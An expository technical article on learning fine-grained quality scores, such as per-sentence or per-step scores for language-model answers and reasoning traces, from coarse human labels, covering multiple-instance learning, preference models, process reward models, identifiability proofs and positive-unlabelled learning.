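# Learning fine-grained quality scores from coarse human labels

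## What a coarse label says about the items it covers

To learn fine-grained quality scores from coarse human labels, a machine learning system uses many human judgements of whole things, such as chatbot answers, documents or medical scans, to work out how good each part is. An *item* is the small unit that needs a score, such as a sentence, a claim, a step of reasoning or a patch of an image. Much of the literature calls this an "instance". A *bag* is the group of items that receives one label together. A *coarse label* is any label that carries less information than the item scores would, because it covers a whole bag, merges categories or leaves cases out.

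People usually collect coarse labels because they are cheaper and faster to get. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (Cheplygina, Tax and Loog, 2014) gives the example of medical images, where having a radiologist mark single pixels as healthy or diseased is very expensive, but tagging the full image is feasible. The same problem arises with language models. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a program could check the final answers to the mathematics problems, but people had to be hired to judge the steps. The filtered data set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

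Coarse labels save less work when a careful person has to judge the whole item. As Lightman and colleagues point out, without an easily checked final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. A person who then records only the overall verdict has done the work of a step label but discarded the mistake's location. Coarse labels take little extra effort when a program can check the result, or when the judgement already exists for another reason, as a patient's diagnosis does.

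### One false sentence under six kinds of label

A chatbot asked about the Moon might answer, "The Moon orbits the Earth. Its gravity raises the ocean tides. It gives off its own light. Astronauts first landed on it in 1969." Only the third sentence is false. If 1 marks a false sentence and 0 a true one, the hidden item labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, one of sixteen possible patterns. The table lists what an annotator might record about this answer and how many of the sixteen patterns would fit each record.

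| Kind of label | Record for the Moon answer | Patterns that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| A label on every sentence | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Count or share of false sentences | 1, or 25% | 4 |
| Coarse grade (good: none false; fair: one or two; poor: three or four) | fair | 10 |
| Presence label | yes, something is false | 15 |
| Positive-only flag on the answer | flag, or no flag | 15, or 16 |
| Preference | another answer is better | 16, with altered odds |

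A *presence label* is a yes or no answer to whether a bag contains at least one item of a given kind. When the label is for false sentences, "no" means that all four sentences are true, while "yes" rules out only that pattern. Learning from labelled bags whose items are unlabelled, usually with presence labels, is called *multiple-instance learning*. In that literature, "positive" means that the thing the annotator looks for is present, so here a false sentence is a positive item and the Moon answer is a positive bag.

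A *label proportion* gives the share of positive items. In *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning*, Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) treat both this and the presence label as statements about the number of positive items. They note that the presence label is strictly weaker, because you can work it out from the share but not the other way round.

A *positive-only label* is a flag that someone raises on finding a fault, so the absence of a flag doesn't show that there is no fault. If nobody presses a "report this answer" button, the answer may be clean, or nobody may have read far enough to find the fault. A flag can also apply to a single item. In a four-sentence answer, a flag on the third sentence marks that sentence as faulty but leaves eight possible combinations of faulty and clean for the other three.

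Fotakis, Kontonis and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels*, model a coarse label as a set of fine labels that the annotator does not tell apart, as when someone who knows cats but not dogs labels every husky "dog". "Fair" is such a set, with ten patterns in it. The table assumes that everyone knows where the bands begin and end, but ordinary grades come without stated boundaries. Charte, Charte and colleagues (2018), in *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems*, also observe that ordered categories in general have an order but no distances, so the step from poor to fair need not equal the step from fair to good.

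A *preference* records that a person chose one answer over another. The standard way to connect preferences with scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If answer A has the score $s(A)$ and answer B the score $s(B)$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A)-s(B))}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, compare this to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points between two players gives the probability that one beats the other. They showed people pairs of short clips and scored each clip as the sum of its moments' scores, so each choice is a coarse label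 on every moment in both clips.

How much we can learn about one sentence from a preference depends on the rival answer. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its sentences' scores. If the rival repeats the Moon answer but changes the third sentence to "It reflects sunlight", the scores of the three shared sentences cancel, and the preference depends only on the two versions of the third sentence. If all four of the rival's sentences are new, the preference depends on the scores of all eight sentences.

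### The rule that joins items to labels

Each row of the table uses an *aggregation rule*, which determines the bag's label from the item values. In *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) write this rule as a function $T$ of the hidden values, such as whether any of them is positive, their mean, their sum, the largest, or the order of two. Sets of item values with the same $T$ produce the same label, so a coarser $T$ gives more sets the same label.

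The problem has no solution without a rule of this kind. Cheplygina and colleagues classify learning tasks by what the labels cover in training and in use, and their scheme has no entry for training on bags and predicting items without strong assumptions. It is also easy to assume the wrong rule. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, contrast the "any positive item" rule with cases in which the label depends on a combination of items. Their examples are a beach picture, which needs both sand and water, and a traffic jam, which needs many cars. Some faults in answers also depend on several sentences together. Two sentences may each be defensible but contradict each other, and "badly organised" describes the whole answer rather than any one sentence.

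For language models, the bag is often a *reasoning trace*, the written steps that lead to an answer. An *outcome label* applies to the whole trace and usually records whether the final answer is right. A *step label* applies to one step. A reward model is trained to score another model's output. An *outcome reward model* scores a complete response, and a *process reward model* scores each step. Lightman and colleagues, whose annotators stopped at the first incorrect step, compare the information that the two kinds of label provide. For a correct solution, both indicate that every step is correct. For an incorrect solution, both show that a mistake exists, but only the step labels show where it is.

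A right answer doesn't always imply right steps, and when it doesn't, the outcome label fails as a presence label for errors. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people read solutions to grade-school problems. They report that in the best earlier result, 14.0% of the solutions with right answers had at least one wrong step. An automatic check of the answer is therefore a different label from a human judgement of the whole solution, though papers often use the automatic check instead.

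The items can also be chosen in different ways. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) use *prefixes* as items, each consisting of the question and the first $t$ steps. They do so because once a step goes wrong, the later steps inherit the error, and there is no clear answer to whether one of those steps is correct in itself.

### Right about every answer, wrong about the sentences

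A model that learns from bag labels usually scores each item, combines the scores with a formula (the *pooling function*) and compares only the combined prediction with the label, so the item scores are not checked individually.

Suppose every answer in the training data has two sentences and a presence label, either "something is false" or "nothing is false". Sentence *a*, "The Moon gives off its own light", is false, and sentence *b*, "The Moon is the brightest object in the night sky", is true. The two always occur together, and all other answers contain only true sentences. A model that marks only *a* as false and a model that marks only *b* as false would both predict every label correctly, even though the second is wrong about both sentences. If the data also included an answer pairing *b* with another true sentence, the second model would predict that answer's label incorrectly.

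Carbonneau and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two decision boundaries that both classify every bag correctly, though only one classifies the items correctly. A model can also do well on items and badly on bags. If it wrongly flags 1% of the items in every clean bag, its accuracy is 99% on clean items but zero on clean bags, because one false alarm is enough to misclassify a bag. In a positive bag, a missed item does not affect bag accuracy as long as the model flags some other item there. Training on bag accuracy therefore weighs item errors very unevenly. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons of algorithms that the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of items. A high score on whole answers is therefore poor evidence of how well a model judges individual sentences.

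### Identifiability, sample cost and computation

When item scores come out wrong, the cause may lie in any of three places, and people tend to run them together.

Item scores are *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed labels, given the stated assumptions, would determine them with unlimited data. In the example above they are not, because the two models would fit equally well even after a million more answers in which *a* and *b* appear together. Fotakis and colleagues give a geometric version in which an observer wants to find the centre of a cloud of points but records only the region into which each point falls. Every centre on the same vertical line produces the same records, so no amount of data can determine the centre's height. Identification can also be partial. Zhang, Wu and colleagues call two models observationally equivalent when they give the observed labels the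 same likelihood. More data can then narrow the candidates only to a group of equivalent models. Comparisons, for instance, determine the scores only up to an added constant.

Even identifiable scores can take many labels to estimate. Suppose *b* appears without *a* in one answer out of 10,000. The labels then determine which sentence is false, but a data set of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Fotakis and colleagues measure the loss by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Coarsening preserves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between any two distributions of fine labels. The number of labels that suffices in their theorems grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so the bound is a hundred times larger when $\alpha$ is 0.1 than when it is 1.

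Even when the labels determine the scores, computing them can be hard. With 40 distinct sentences, there are about a trillion ways to label them true or false, too many for a method that tries them all to be practical. Algorithms can often avoid this search, but Fotakis and colleagues prove that for some simple-looking coarsenings, no fast algorithm can match the observed distribution unless RP = NP, an equality in complexity theory that is widely doubted. So a failed training run does not prove that the labels lacked the information, and a proof of identifiability does not guarantee that a particular training method will find the scores.

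### What "step quality" can mean

All of this presupposes a definite thing to recover, and the literature uses the phrase for at least three.

Correctness is the simplest meaning an item's score can have. The third sentence in the Moon example is false regardless of what anyone thinks of the answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines its scores by correctness, and warns in a footnote that other work uses "process reward model" for models that estimate the chance of eventual success.

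A step's contribution to the human's judgement is how much it raises or lowers a person's verdict on the whole. A teacher might fail the Moon answer for its third sentence, while a reader who only wanted to know about tides might barely mark it down. A true but rude sentence can have a large negative contribution. The terms in a sum fitted to preferences are estimates of this contribution. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* fits such a sum, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) does the same with people's choices between driving trajectories.

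*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given the problem and the steps so far. This probability depends on who completes the solution, so *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines it relative to a particular language model. Someone solving $3x = 12$ may write $x = 5$, check it, and correct it in the next line, so the chance of success stays high even though the step was wrong. In a harder problem, a valid substitution may lead to algebra that the solver can't finish. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish process reward models, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict future success.

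Final-answer labels bear most directly on an item's chance of success, preference labels on its contribution to a person's verdict, and "does it contain an error" labels on its correctness. Using one of these labels to estimate a different quantity requires a further assumption, such as that wrong steps lead to wrong answers. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025), on software agents, scores a step's odds of success separately from its helpfulness. It defines helpfulness as contribution to completing the task (a fifth for each of five correct steps), which isn't quite the same as contribution to a person's verdict.

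Human step labels can also mix the meanings. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", defined as a step that either states something incorrect or has to be undone before the correct solution can be reached. The first criterion concerns whether the step is correct, and the second concerns the prospects of solving the problem from there. Lightman and colleagues told annotators to label correct steps "positive" if they made progress and "neutral" if they didn't, so whether a correct step that makes no progress counts as good depends on how one later interprets "neutral".

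## Proofs about presence labels: when "something here is wrong" reveals which item

Suppose every answer in a data set has one true sentence and one false one, and annotators record only whether an answer contains something false. Every answer then gets the same label, and the labels would stay the same if the true sentences were false and the false ones true. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) uses a case like this to show that bag labels (here, labels on whole answers) are not in general enough to classify items (here, sentences).

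Labels that vary don't necessarily help, as the two Moon sentences that always occurred together showed. *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (Doran and Ray, 2016) gives a similar example of pictures labelled for spoons, in which spoons and forks always appear together. A picture of a fork alone, labelled "no spoon", would show that the labels refer to spoons and not forks. The positive results about items all need some guarantee that such examples occur, and they differ mainly in where that guarantee comes from.

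### Independent items

In Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, the guarantee comes from chance, because every item in every bag is an independent draw from the same distribution. Their proof is a reduction, which turns the problem into one that other people have already solved. Take one item at random from each bag and give it the bag's label. A bad item always gets the label "bad", because its presence makes the bag positive. A good item gets the label "good" only if the other $n-1$ items in its bag are good too. If a share $p$ of all items is bad, a good item therefore gets the wrong label with probability

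$$1-(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

This is ordinary learning from items with one-sided noise, where only good items get wrong labels, and each good item is equally likely to get one.

With $p = 0.1$, a good item gets the label "bad" with probability 0.34 in bags of 5 and 0.95 in bags of 30. A bad item always gets that label, so larger bags increase the data needed to tell the two kinds apart, but the item labels remain identifiable as long as some items are good. Suppose the same sentence appears in many answers. One answer without the label "bad" is enough to prove the sentence good. If every answer containing it has been labeled "bad", three appearances in bags of 5 bring the chance that a good sentence would have such a record below 5%. In bags of 30, it takes 63 appearances.

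Sabato and Tishby state the consequence as a theorem about probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm must with high probability find a rule with a small error. If an algorithm can learn a family of rules in polynomial time from items with one-sided random noise, then some algorithm can learn it in polynomial time from independent bags. The theorem applies widely because, according to Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), every problem known to be efficiently PAC-learnable is also known to be efficiently learnable with this kind of noise, though nobody had proved that the first implies the second.

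The weak point of these proofs is the assumption that items are independent. The sentences of an answer share a topic and often a misunderstanding, and each step of a calculation builds on earlier steps. Doran and Ray make the same objection for drug design, where the bag is a molecule and the items are the shapes it can take. If the shapes were drawn independently from one distribution, different molecules would take the same shapes.

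### Good items must also turn up in clean bags

Doran and Ray drop independence and require the useful cases directly. Draw a bag at random and then draw an item $x$ from it. For every good item there must be a chance of at least $\gamma > 0$ that the bag is clean:

$$P(\text{bag is clean} \mid x) \ge \gamma.$$

Items in the same bag may otherwise depend on each other in any way. If they are independent, $\gamma = (1-p)^{n-1}$, which is 0.66 and 0.05 for the two bag sizes above. For the fork, $\gamma$ is zero.

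The learning strategy in their proof has two parts. Keep only the rules that call every item from a clean bag good, and among these choose the one that calls the most items from positive bags bad. A rule that flags good items fails the requirement once those items appear in clean bags, and a rule that misses bad items loses to one that catches them. Doran and Ray show that the number of items needed, each with its bag's label, is at most of the order

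$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(V\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error rate on items, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure, and $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. Apart from the logarithm, the bound grows as $1/\gamma$. At $p = 0.1$, increasing the bag size from 5 to 30 multiplies $1/\gamma$ by 14, and for independent bags of 100, $1/\gamma$ is about 34,000.

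The proof's strategy still works if annotators sometimes mark a clean bag as positive, although $\gamma$ goes down. A bad item in a bag labelled "clean" is more serious, because the strategy then rejects the true rule. Automatic checks of final answers mislabel bags this way whenever wrong steps lead to a right answer. Solutions in which the writer notices and repairs an error cause the same problem. Jia and colleagues suggest removing the retracted steps before scoring such a solution, so that each item is the argument as it currently stands.

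### The M-assumption and what follows from it

Jia and colleagues need a similar condition for a neural network that learns by minimising a loss. Their *M-assumption* is that there is a constant $M$ such that, for every set $S$ of good items that has a non-zero chance of appearing in a bag,

$$\frac{P(\text{bag is positive and contains an item from } S)}{P(\text{bag is clean and contains an item from } S)} \le M.$$

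The condition covers sets because a particular passage of text may have almost no chance of appearing again. For a single item that appears at most once per bag, in bags of equal size, the bound is the same as Doran and Ray's with $\gamma = 1/(1+M)$, so a $\gamma$ of 0.05 corresponds to an $M$ of about 20. More generally, if no bag has more than $N$ items, a positive $\gamma$ guarantees a finite $M$ of at most $N(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, and a finite $M$ guarantees a $\gamma$ of at least $1/(1+MN)$. So the condition isn't really new, though the theorem about the loss is.

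The network gives each item a score between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). It predicts the bag's label by averaging these scores, weighting an item with score $s$ in proportion to $e^{s/\alpha}$. As the *temperature* $\alpha$ increases from near zero, the prediction moves from close to the highest score towards the plain average. The loss for a bag is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Theorem 3.1 states that, at a sufficiently small temperature, only the true item labels minimise the expected loss, ignoring items that have no chance of appearing.

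We first prove that any scoring that minimizes the loss gives every bad item a score of 1. If some bad items scored below 1, we could raise those scores to 1. Every bag containing one of these items is positive, and raising a score all the way to 1 always increases the weighted average, so the predictions for these bags would improve. No other bag would change. The loss would therefore fall, so the original scoring couldn't have minimized it. This part of the proof works at any temperature and doesn't use the M-assumption.

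Now every bad item scores 1, and suppose that some good items score above 0. Lower those scores to 0. The prediction for each clean bag becomes exactly right. In positive bags, lowering a high score can reduce the average and so do some harm, but the bad item in each positive bag keeps the average at $1-\alpha u$ or more, where $u$ depends only on the largest bag size. The harm per positive bag is therefore at most $-\log(1-\alpha u)$, which goes to zero with the temperature. A clean bag in which a good item had a score close to 1 gains at least $-\log(\alpha(2u+1))$, which grows without limit as the temperature falls. Since there are at most $M$ such positive bags for each such clean bag, the change reduces the total loss if

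$$-\log(\alpha(2u+1)) + M\log(1-\alpha u) > 0.$$

Good items with lower scores, up to $1-\alpha(u+1)$, pull the average down in positive bags, so setting them to 0 does no harm there. The minimum therefore has no false alarms either. Without the M-assumption, a good item could appear in so many positive bags per clean bag that the small harms would add up to more than the gain.

The proof also needs the temperature $\alpha$ to be less than $1/(2(u+1))$, which is below 0.5 for bags of any size above one. With traces of up to 30 steps and $M = 20$, both inequalities hold only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.043. Jia and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 in their main experiments, so the proof doesn't cover those runs. They also note that the theorem describes where the minimum is but doesn't show that training reaches it.

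### Correct openings that nearly always end badly

The M-assumption, which Jia and colleagues call mild, does not seem mild for reasoning traces. The items in a trace are its prefixes, and every prefix includes the question. Suppose the language model that wrote the training solutions never solves one of the questions but often gets the first step right. The correct prefixes for that question then appear only in positive bags, so no finite $M$ is large enough. Because $M$ has to cover every set of good items, one such question breaks the assumption for the whole data set.

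If the model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts after a correct first step, the assumption can hold only if $M$ is at least 999. A thousand attempts with that opening would still have a 37% chance of containing no successes. In practice, long openings seldom repeat word for word, so the network has to score each opening partly from how similar openings turned out.

A correct prefix that never leads to a right answer looks the same in the data as an incorrect one. The labels can therefore identify correctness only for prefixes from which the solver sometimes succeeds, so the difference between a step's correctness and its chance of success matters again. One option is to use a stronger solver. Another is to drop the questions that the solver never answers correctly. That might make the assumption hold for the remaining questions, but the network would then have to generalize from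 easier questions to the hardest ones.

### Nested prefixes

Prefixes cause another problem, because each contains all the shorter ones. If the first mistake in a five-step trace is in step 3, every prefix from there on contains it, so the correct labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The last prefix is the whole trace, so the two always have the same label. A model could therefore predict every bag label correctly by labelling the finished trace correctly and giving every earlier prefix a 0. It would be an outcome reward model, and its labels would not show where the mistake is. Requiring every prefix after a 1 to be labelled 1 doesn't exclude this solution, because 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 meets that requirement.

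With unlimited data, the M-assumption rules out the case where only the last prefix is bad. In that case, the prefix ending in step 3 would be a good item that never appears in a clean trace, which the assumption forbids. More generally, under the assumption an item is bad exactly when it never appears in a clean bag, so the labels determine which items are bad.

This settles identifiability, but training minimises a loss, and whether the correct labels have a lower loss than incorrect ones depends on the pooling function. The table gives the loss on the five-step trace for three sets of prefix scores. Max pooling uses the highest prefix score as the prediction for the whole trace.

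| Scores for the five prefixes | Max pooling | Weighted average, $\alpha = 0.2$ | Weighted average, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (correct) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 (last prefix only) | 0 | 0.027 | 0.90 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (everything flagged) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max pooling gives the correct scores and the last-prefix solution the same loss on this trace, and clean traces don't separate them either. The weighted average does separate them, because leaving a bad prefix at 0 lowers the average. This part of the proof raises the scores of bad items to 1, so within the training loss, the pooling function rather than the M-assumption rules out flagging only the last prefix. When Jia and colleagues tried max pooling on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, its scores in wrong solutions stayed near zero until the final step and then rose sharply.

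The bottom row of the table shows why the M-assumption is needed. Flagging everything gives the lowest loss on a wrong trace, and only clean traces that begin with the same two steps can make those false alarms increase the total loss. At $\alpha = 1$, there may not be enough of these clean traces to prevent the false alarms. If the clean traces also have five steps, and there are more than about eight wrong traces like the one in the table for each clean trace with the same opening, then raising the scores of the two correct prefixes slightly above zero lowers the total loss. The theorem therefore needs its temperature limit.

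Lowering the temperature also has a drawback. At $\alpha = 0.043$, a model that flags only the last prefix of a wrong 30-step trace has a loss of about two billionths. The correct scores still have a lower loss, but the difference is far too small to help training much. Jia and colleagues describe the same conflict in general terms, saying that a very small temperature concentrates the training signal on one item and leaves too little for the other bad items in the bag.

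### Rates from yes-or-no labels

Presence labels can also reveal quantities. Suppose that each kind of sentence has its own error rate, the average number of errors per sentence, and that errors occur independently, following a Poisson distribution. The rates of the sentences in an answer then add up, and

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - e^{-\text{total rate}}.$$

The total rate is therefore $-\log(1-P)$, which we can estimate from the share of similar answers that annotators mark as containing an error. A yes-or-no item that is independently bad with probability $p$ fits the same formula, with a rate of $-\log(1-p)$.

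Suppose a sentence giving a date has an error rate of 0.1 and a sentence with a quotation has a rate of 0.3. If every answer has one of each, 33% of the answers contain an error. We can work out from this that the rates add up to 0.4, but rates of 0.2 and 0.2 would fit just as well, and more answers with the same mixture won't change that. If other answers have two dates and one quotation, 39% of them contain an error, for a total of 0.5. The extra date must account for the difference of 0.1, which leaves 0.3 for the quotation. With more kinds of sentence, each mixture still gives one linear equation, and we need as many independent equations as there are unknown rates.

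The estimates become less precise as errors become more common. With 1,000 answers in each set, the standard error on the date's rate is about 0.03. If both sets also contained other sentences with a combined rate of 4.6, more than 99% of answers would contain an error. The standard error would then be about 0.56, several times the date's rate.

All this depends on items going wrong independently. If the extra date is wrong only in answers where something else is already wrong, adding it doesn't change the share of positive answers, and the formula gives it an error rate of zero.

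In ecology, Royle and Nichols (2003) used a related model to estimate animal abundance from repeated surveys that record only whether anyone detected a species at a site. If a site has $N$ animals and a surveyor detects each one with probability $r$, the chance of at least one detection is $1-(1-r)^N$, so sites with more animals produce more detections. Nobody observes $N$, so the model needs an assumption about how $N$ varies between sites, such as a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$.

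With a single visit to each site, the chance of finding nothing is $e^{-\lambda r}$. This determines only the product $\lambda r$, so it can't distinguish many animals that are hard to spot from a few that are easy to spot. With two visits, the chance of finding nothing on either is $e^{-\lambda r(2-r)}$. Dividing the logarithm of this probability by the logarithm of the single-visit one gives $2-r$, which determines $r$ and then $\lambda$. If sites have two animals on average ($\lambda = 2$) and surveyors detect each with probability $r = 0.5$, they find nothing at 37% of sites on a single visit and at 22% of sites over two visits.

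These two percentages also fit a quite different model, in which 82% of sites are occupied and each visit to an occupied site has a 77% chance of a detection, however many animals are there. This model gives each possible pair of results the same probability as the Poisson model does, but it contains no information about the number of animals. The estimate of two per site therefore depends on the Poisson assumption as well as the data. A third visit would distinguish these two models, although others could still fit. The same caution would apply to estimating the number of errors in an answer from several annotators' reports of whether they found any.

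### When the computation is hard, and why whole bags are easier

Doran and Ray's bound concerns only the number of labels, and carrying out their strategy exactly is often NP-hard. The best-known hardness result for multiple-instance learning, from *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, 2000), concerns rules that classify an item as positive when each of its measurements falls within a certain range. With two measurements, such a rule is a rectangle on a graph.

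Sabato and Tishby explain that an algorithm that could learn these rules for every distribution of bags, in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of measurements, could also learn DNF formulas, which are conditions of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)". If the algorithm has to return a rectangle, this is possible only if RP = NP, the same doubtful equality that limits the coarse-label algorithms of Fotakis and colleagues. If it may return any kind of classifier, it would solve a problem that was still open for general distributions when Sabato and Tishby wrote.

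One rectangle can represent a formula with two alternatives, such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and headache)", if each patient becomes a bag of two items. Each item has two blocks of measurements. The first item holds the patient's symptoms in its first block and neutral values in its second, and the second item holds them the other way round. The rectangle requires fever and cough in the first block and rash and headache in the second, but its ranges also include the neutral values. The first item therefore falls inside the rectangle exactly when the patient has fever and cough, and the second exactly when the patient has rash and headache. The bag is positive exactly when the formula is true, so learning the rectangle from bags means learning the formula.

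Both items in each of these bags describe the same patient, so they are about as dependent as items can be. If the items are independent instead, a theorem in an article by Auer shows that rectangles are learnable, and Blum and Kalai give a polynomial-time algorithm that needs roughly $d^2r/\varepsilon^2$ bags, ignoring logarithms, for $d$ measurements, $r$ items per bag and an error of $\varepsilon$. The hardness result also concerns only the worst case, and Sabato and Tishby note that efficient learning may still be possible in other cases.

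Predicting the labels of whole bags needs much weaker conditions. Sabato and Tishby prove that the number of bags required grows only logarithmically with bag size, whatever the dependence between items. This follows from counting the possible labelings. A sample of $m$ bags with $r$ items each contains $mr$ items, and two rules that agree on all the items also agree on all the bags, so there are no more ways to label the bags than to label the items. For a family of rules with VC dimension $V$, the number of ways to label the items grows at most roughly as $(mr)^V$, and the amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of that number.

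This argument does not require good items to appear in clean bags. When every bag is positive, a program that always answers "positive" makes no mistakes on bags but gives no information about which items are bad. Doran and Ray show that accuracy on items does carry over to bags, since the error rate on bags is at most the error rate on items times the largest bag size.

Sabato and Tishby also show how to build an efficient algorithm for bags from any efficient learner of single items that can handle one-sided errors. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, give another for items that need not come from the same distribution. It works if the bag label never decreases when an item value rises, and if the rule for items is either a smooth S-shaped function or a straight boundary with a clear gap on both sides. Both results guarantee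 correct labels only for future bags from the same source as the training data, not for the items inside them. In the spoon example, the fork detector would label pictures correctly unless one showed a fork on its own.

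## Proofs about missing flags and coarse grades

Even when a label applies to a single item, it can leave that item's quality uncertain. A reader may flag some bad sentences and overlook others, so an unflagged sentence may still be bad. A reader may also give each sentence a grade that covers a range of quality, so sentences with the same grade may differ in quality.

### One flag rate, two unknown rates

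Researchers call learning from positive-only labels *positive-unlabelled learning*, because each item is either a confirmed positive (here, a bad sentence) or unlabelled. Suppose nobody ever flags a good sentence. A sentence then gets a flag only if it is bad and a reader notices and reports the fault. For sentences with features $x$, such as their topic and wording,

$$P(\text{flag} \mid x) = c(x)\,P(\text{bad} \mid x),$$

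where $c(x)$ is the chance that a bad sentence with those features gets a flag. Even unlimited data reveal only the product. A flag rate of 0.2 fits a true rate of 0.4 with $c = 0.5$, a true rate of 0.2 with $c = 1$, and even a true rate of 1 with $c = 0.2$. The flag rate is therefore a lower limit on the true rate. If we know that readers catch at least half of the bad sentences, the true rate must lie between 0.2 and 0.4.

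Weng and Engelhard (2026), in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, study the same problem in medical records, where a diagnosis works like a flag and an undiagnosed patient may be healthy or may be diagnosed after the records end. They point out that multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it, or swapping the two factors, doesn't change the model's fit.

They simulated 4,000 patients with four measurements each. Two measurements determined whether a patient had the condition, and the other two determined how soon the diagnosis came. They scored each model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that could use all four measurements to predict both the condition and the time to diagnosis averaged 0.57, and its results varied widely between runs because it often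 failed to separate the two. When the researchers restricted the diagnosis part of the model to the two measurements that affected diagnosis, the score rose to 0.90, matching a model trained on patients' true conditions. Treating every undiagnosed patient as healthy gave 0.81, so in this simulation, ignoring missing diagnoses worked better than modeling them without a way to separate the condition from the time to diagnosis.

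### If every bad item has the same chance of a flag

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that every bad item has the same probability $c$ of being flagged. The true rate is then the flag rate divided by $c$, so the flag rates rank the items correctly even if $c$ is unknown. This ranking is enough to pick the better of two sentences.

Calculating the rates themselves does require $c$, and so does treating unflagged items properly. If 20% of sentences are flagged and $c = 0.5$, then 40% are bad and half of those have no flag, so 20 of every 80 unflagged sentences are bad. Elkan and Noto would enter each unflagged sentence in the training data twice, as bad with a weight of 0.25 and as good with a weight of 0.75.

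We can calculate $c$ by dividing the overall flag rate by the *prevalence*, the share of all items that are bad. A small audit can estimate the prevalence. Suppose readers flag 2% of all sentences, and careful checkers find 15 bad ones among 500 randomly chosen unflagged sentences. Then about 4.9% of all sentences are bad, and readers catch about 40% of them. Because the checkers found only 15 bad sentences, sampling error gives $c$ a range of roughly 30% to 55%.

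Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ without an audit, by averaging the predicted flag rates of the flagged items. Their derivation assumes that a flagged item's features guarantee that it is bad. But a flag shows only that this particular sentence is bad, and other sentences with the same features may be good. Suppose all sentences have the same features, 40% are bad, and $c = 0.5$. The average predicted flag rate is then 0.2, so the method would estimate $c$ as 0.2 and conclude that every sentence is bad. The estimate was much closer in their own illustration with two clouds of points, at 0.1928 for a true value of 0.2.

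We can find $c$ if *some* recognisable kind of item is always bad. For example, if citations of non-existent papers are always bad and readers flag 30% of them, $c$ is 0.3, and a kind of sentence that readers flag 12% of the time is actually bad 40% of the time. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) lists several versions of this assumption. The weakest, *irreducibility*, requires that the distribution of good items is not a mixture that contains the distribution of bad ones.

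The algebra in *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows what irreducibility excludes. Suppose 40% of items are bad, and we move a random half of them, flagged and unflagged alike, into the "good" group. We then swap each flagged item that moved for an unflagged item with the same features from the bad group, so that all the flagged items stay bad. The prevalence is now 20% and $c$ has doubled (which is possible if it was at most 0.5), but the observed distributions are the same. Irreducibility rules out this second description because its good group contains a copy of the bad group. In effect, it selects the highest prevalence that fits the data. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes this as preferring the solution in which the two groups differ as much as possible.

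That preference may be wrong. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) notes that irreducibility fails when every item has some minimum chance of being good. This seems likely for qualities such as rudeness or poor explanation, where readers disagree even about the worst cases. If the worst kind of sentence is bad 75% of the time, its flag rate is three quarters of $c$. Using that flag rate as $c$ would overestimate every true rate by a third.

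### The dispute over presence-only records

Ecologists have this problem with *presence-only records*, such as museum specimens, which show where people found a species but not where they looked and didn't find it. Comparing these records with a separate background sample of locations shows how much more often records come from one kind of place than another, but not what share of places the species occupies. Royle and colleagues proposed a way to estimate that share in 2012. Hastie and Fithian (2013), in *Inference from presence-only data; the ongoing controversy*, replied that ecologists can't estimate it from such data without making unjustified simplifying assumptions.

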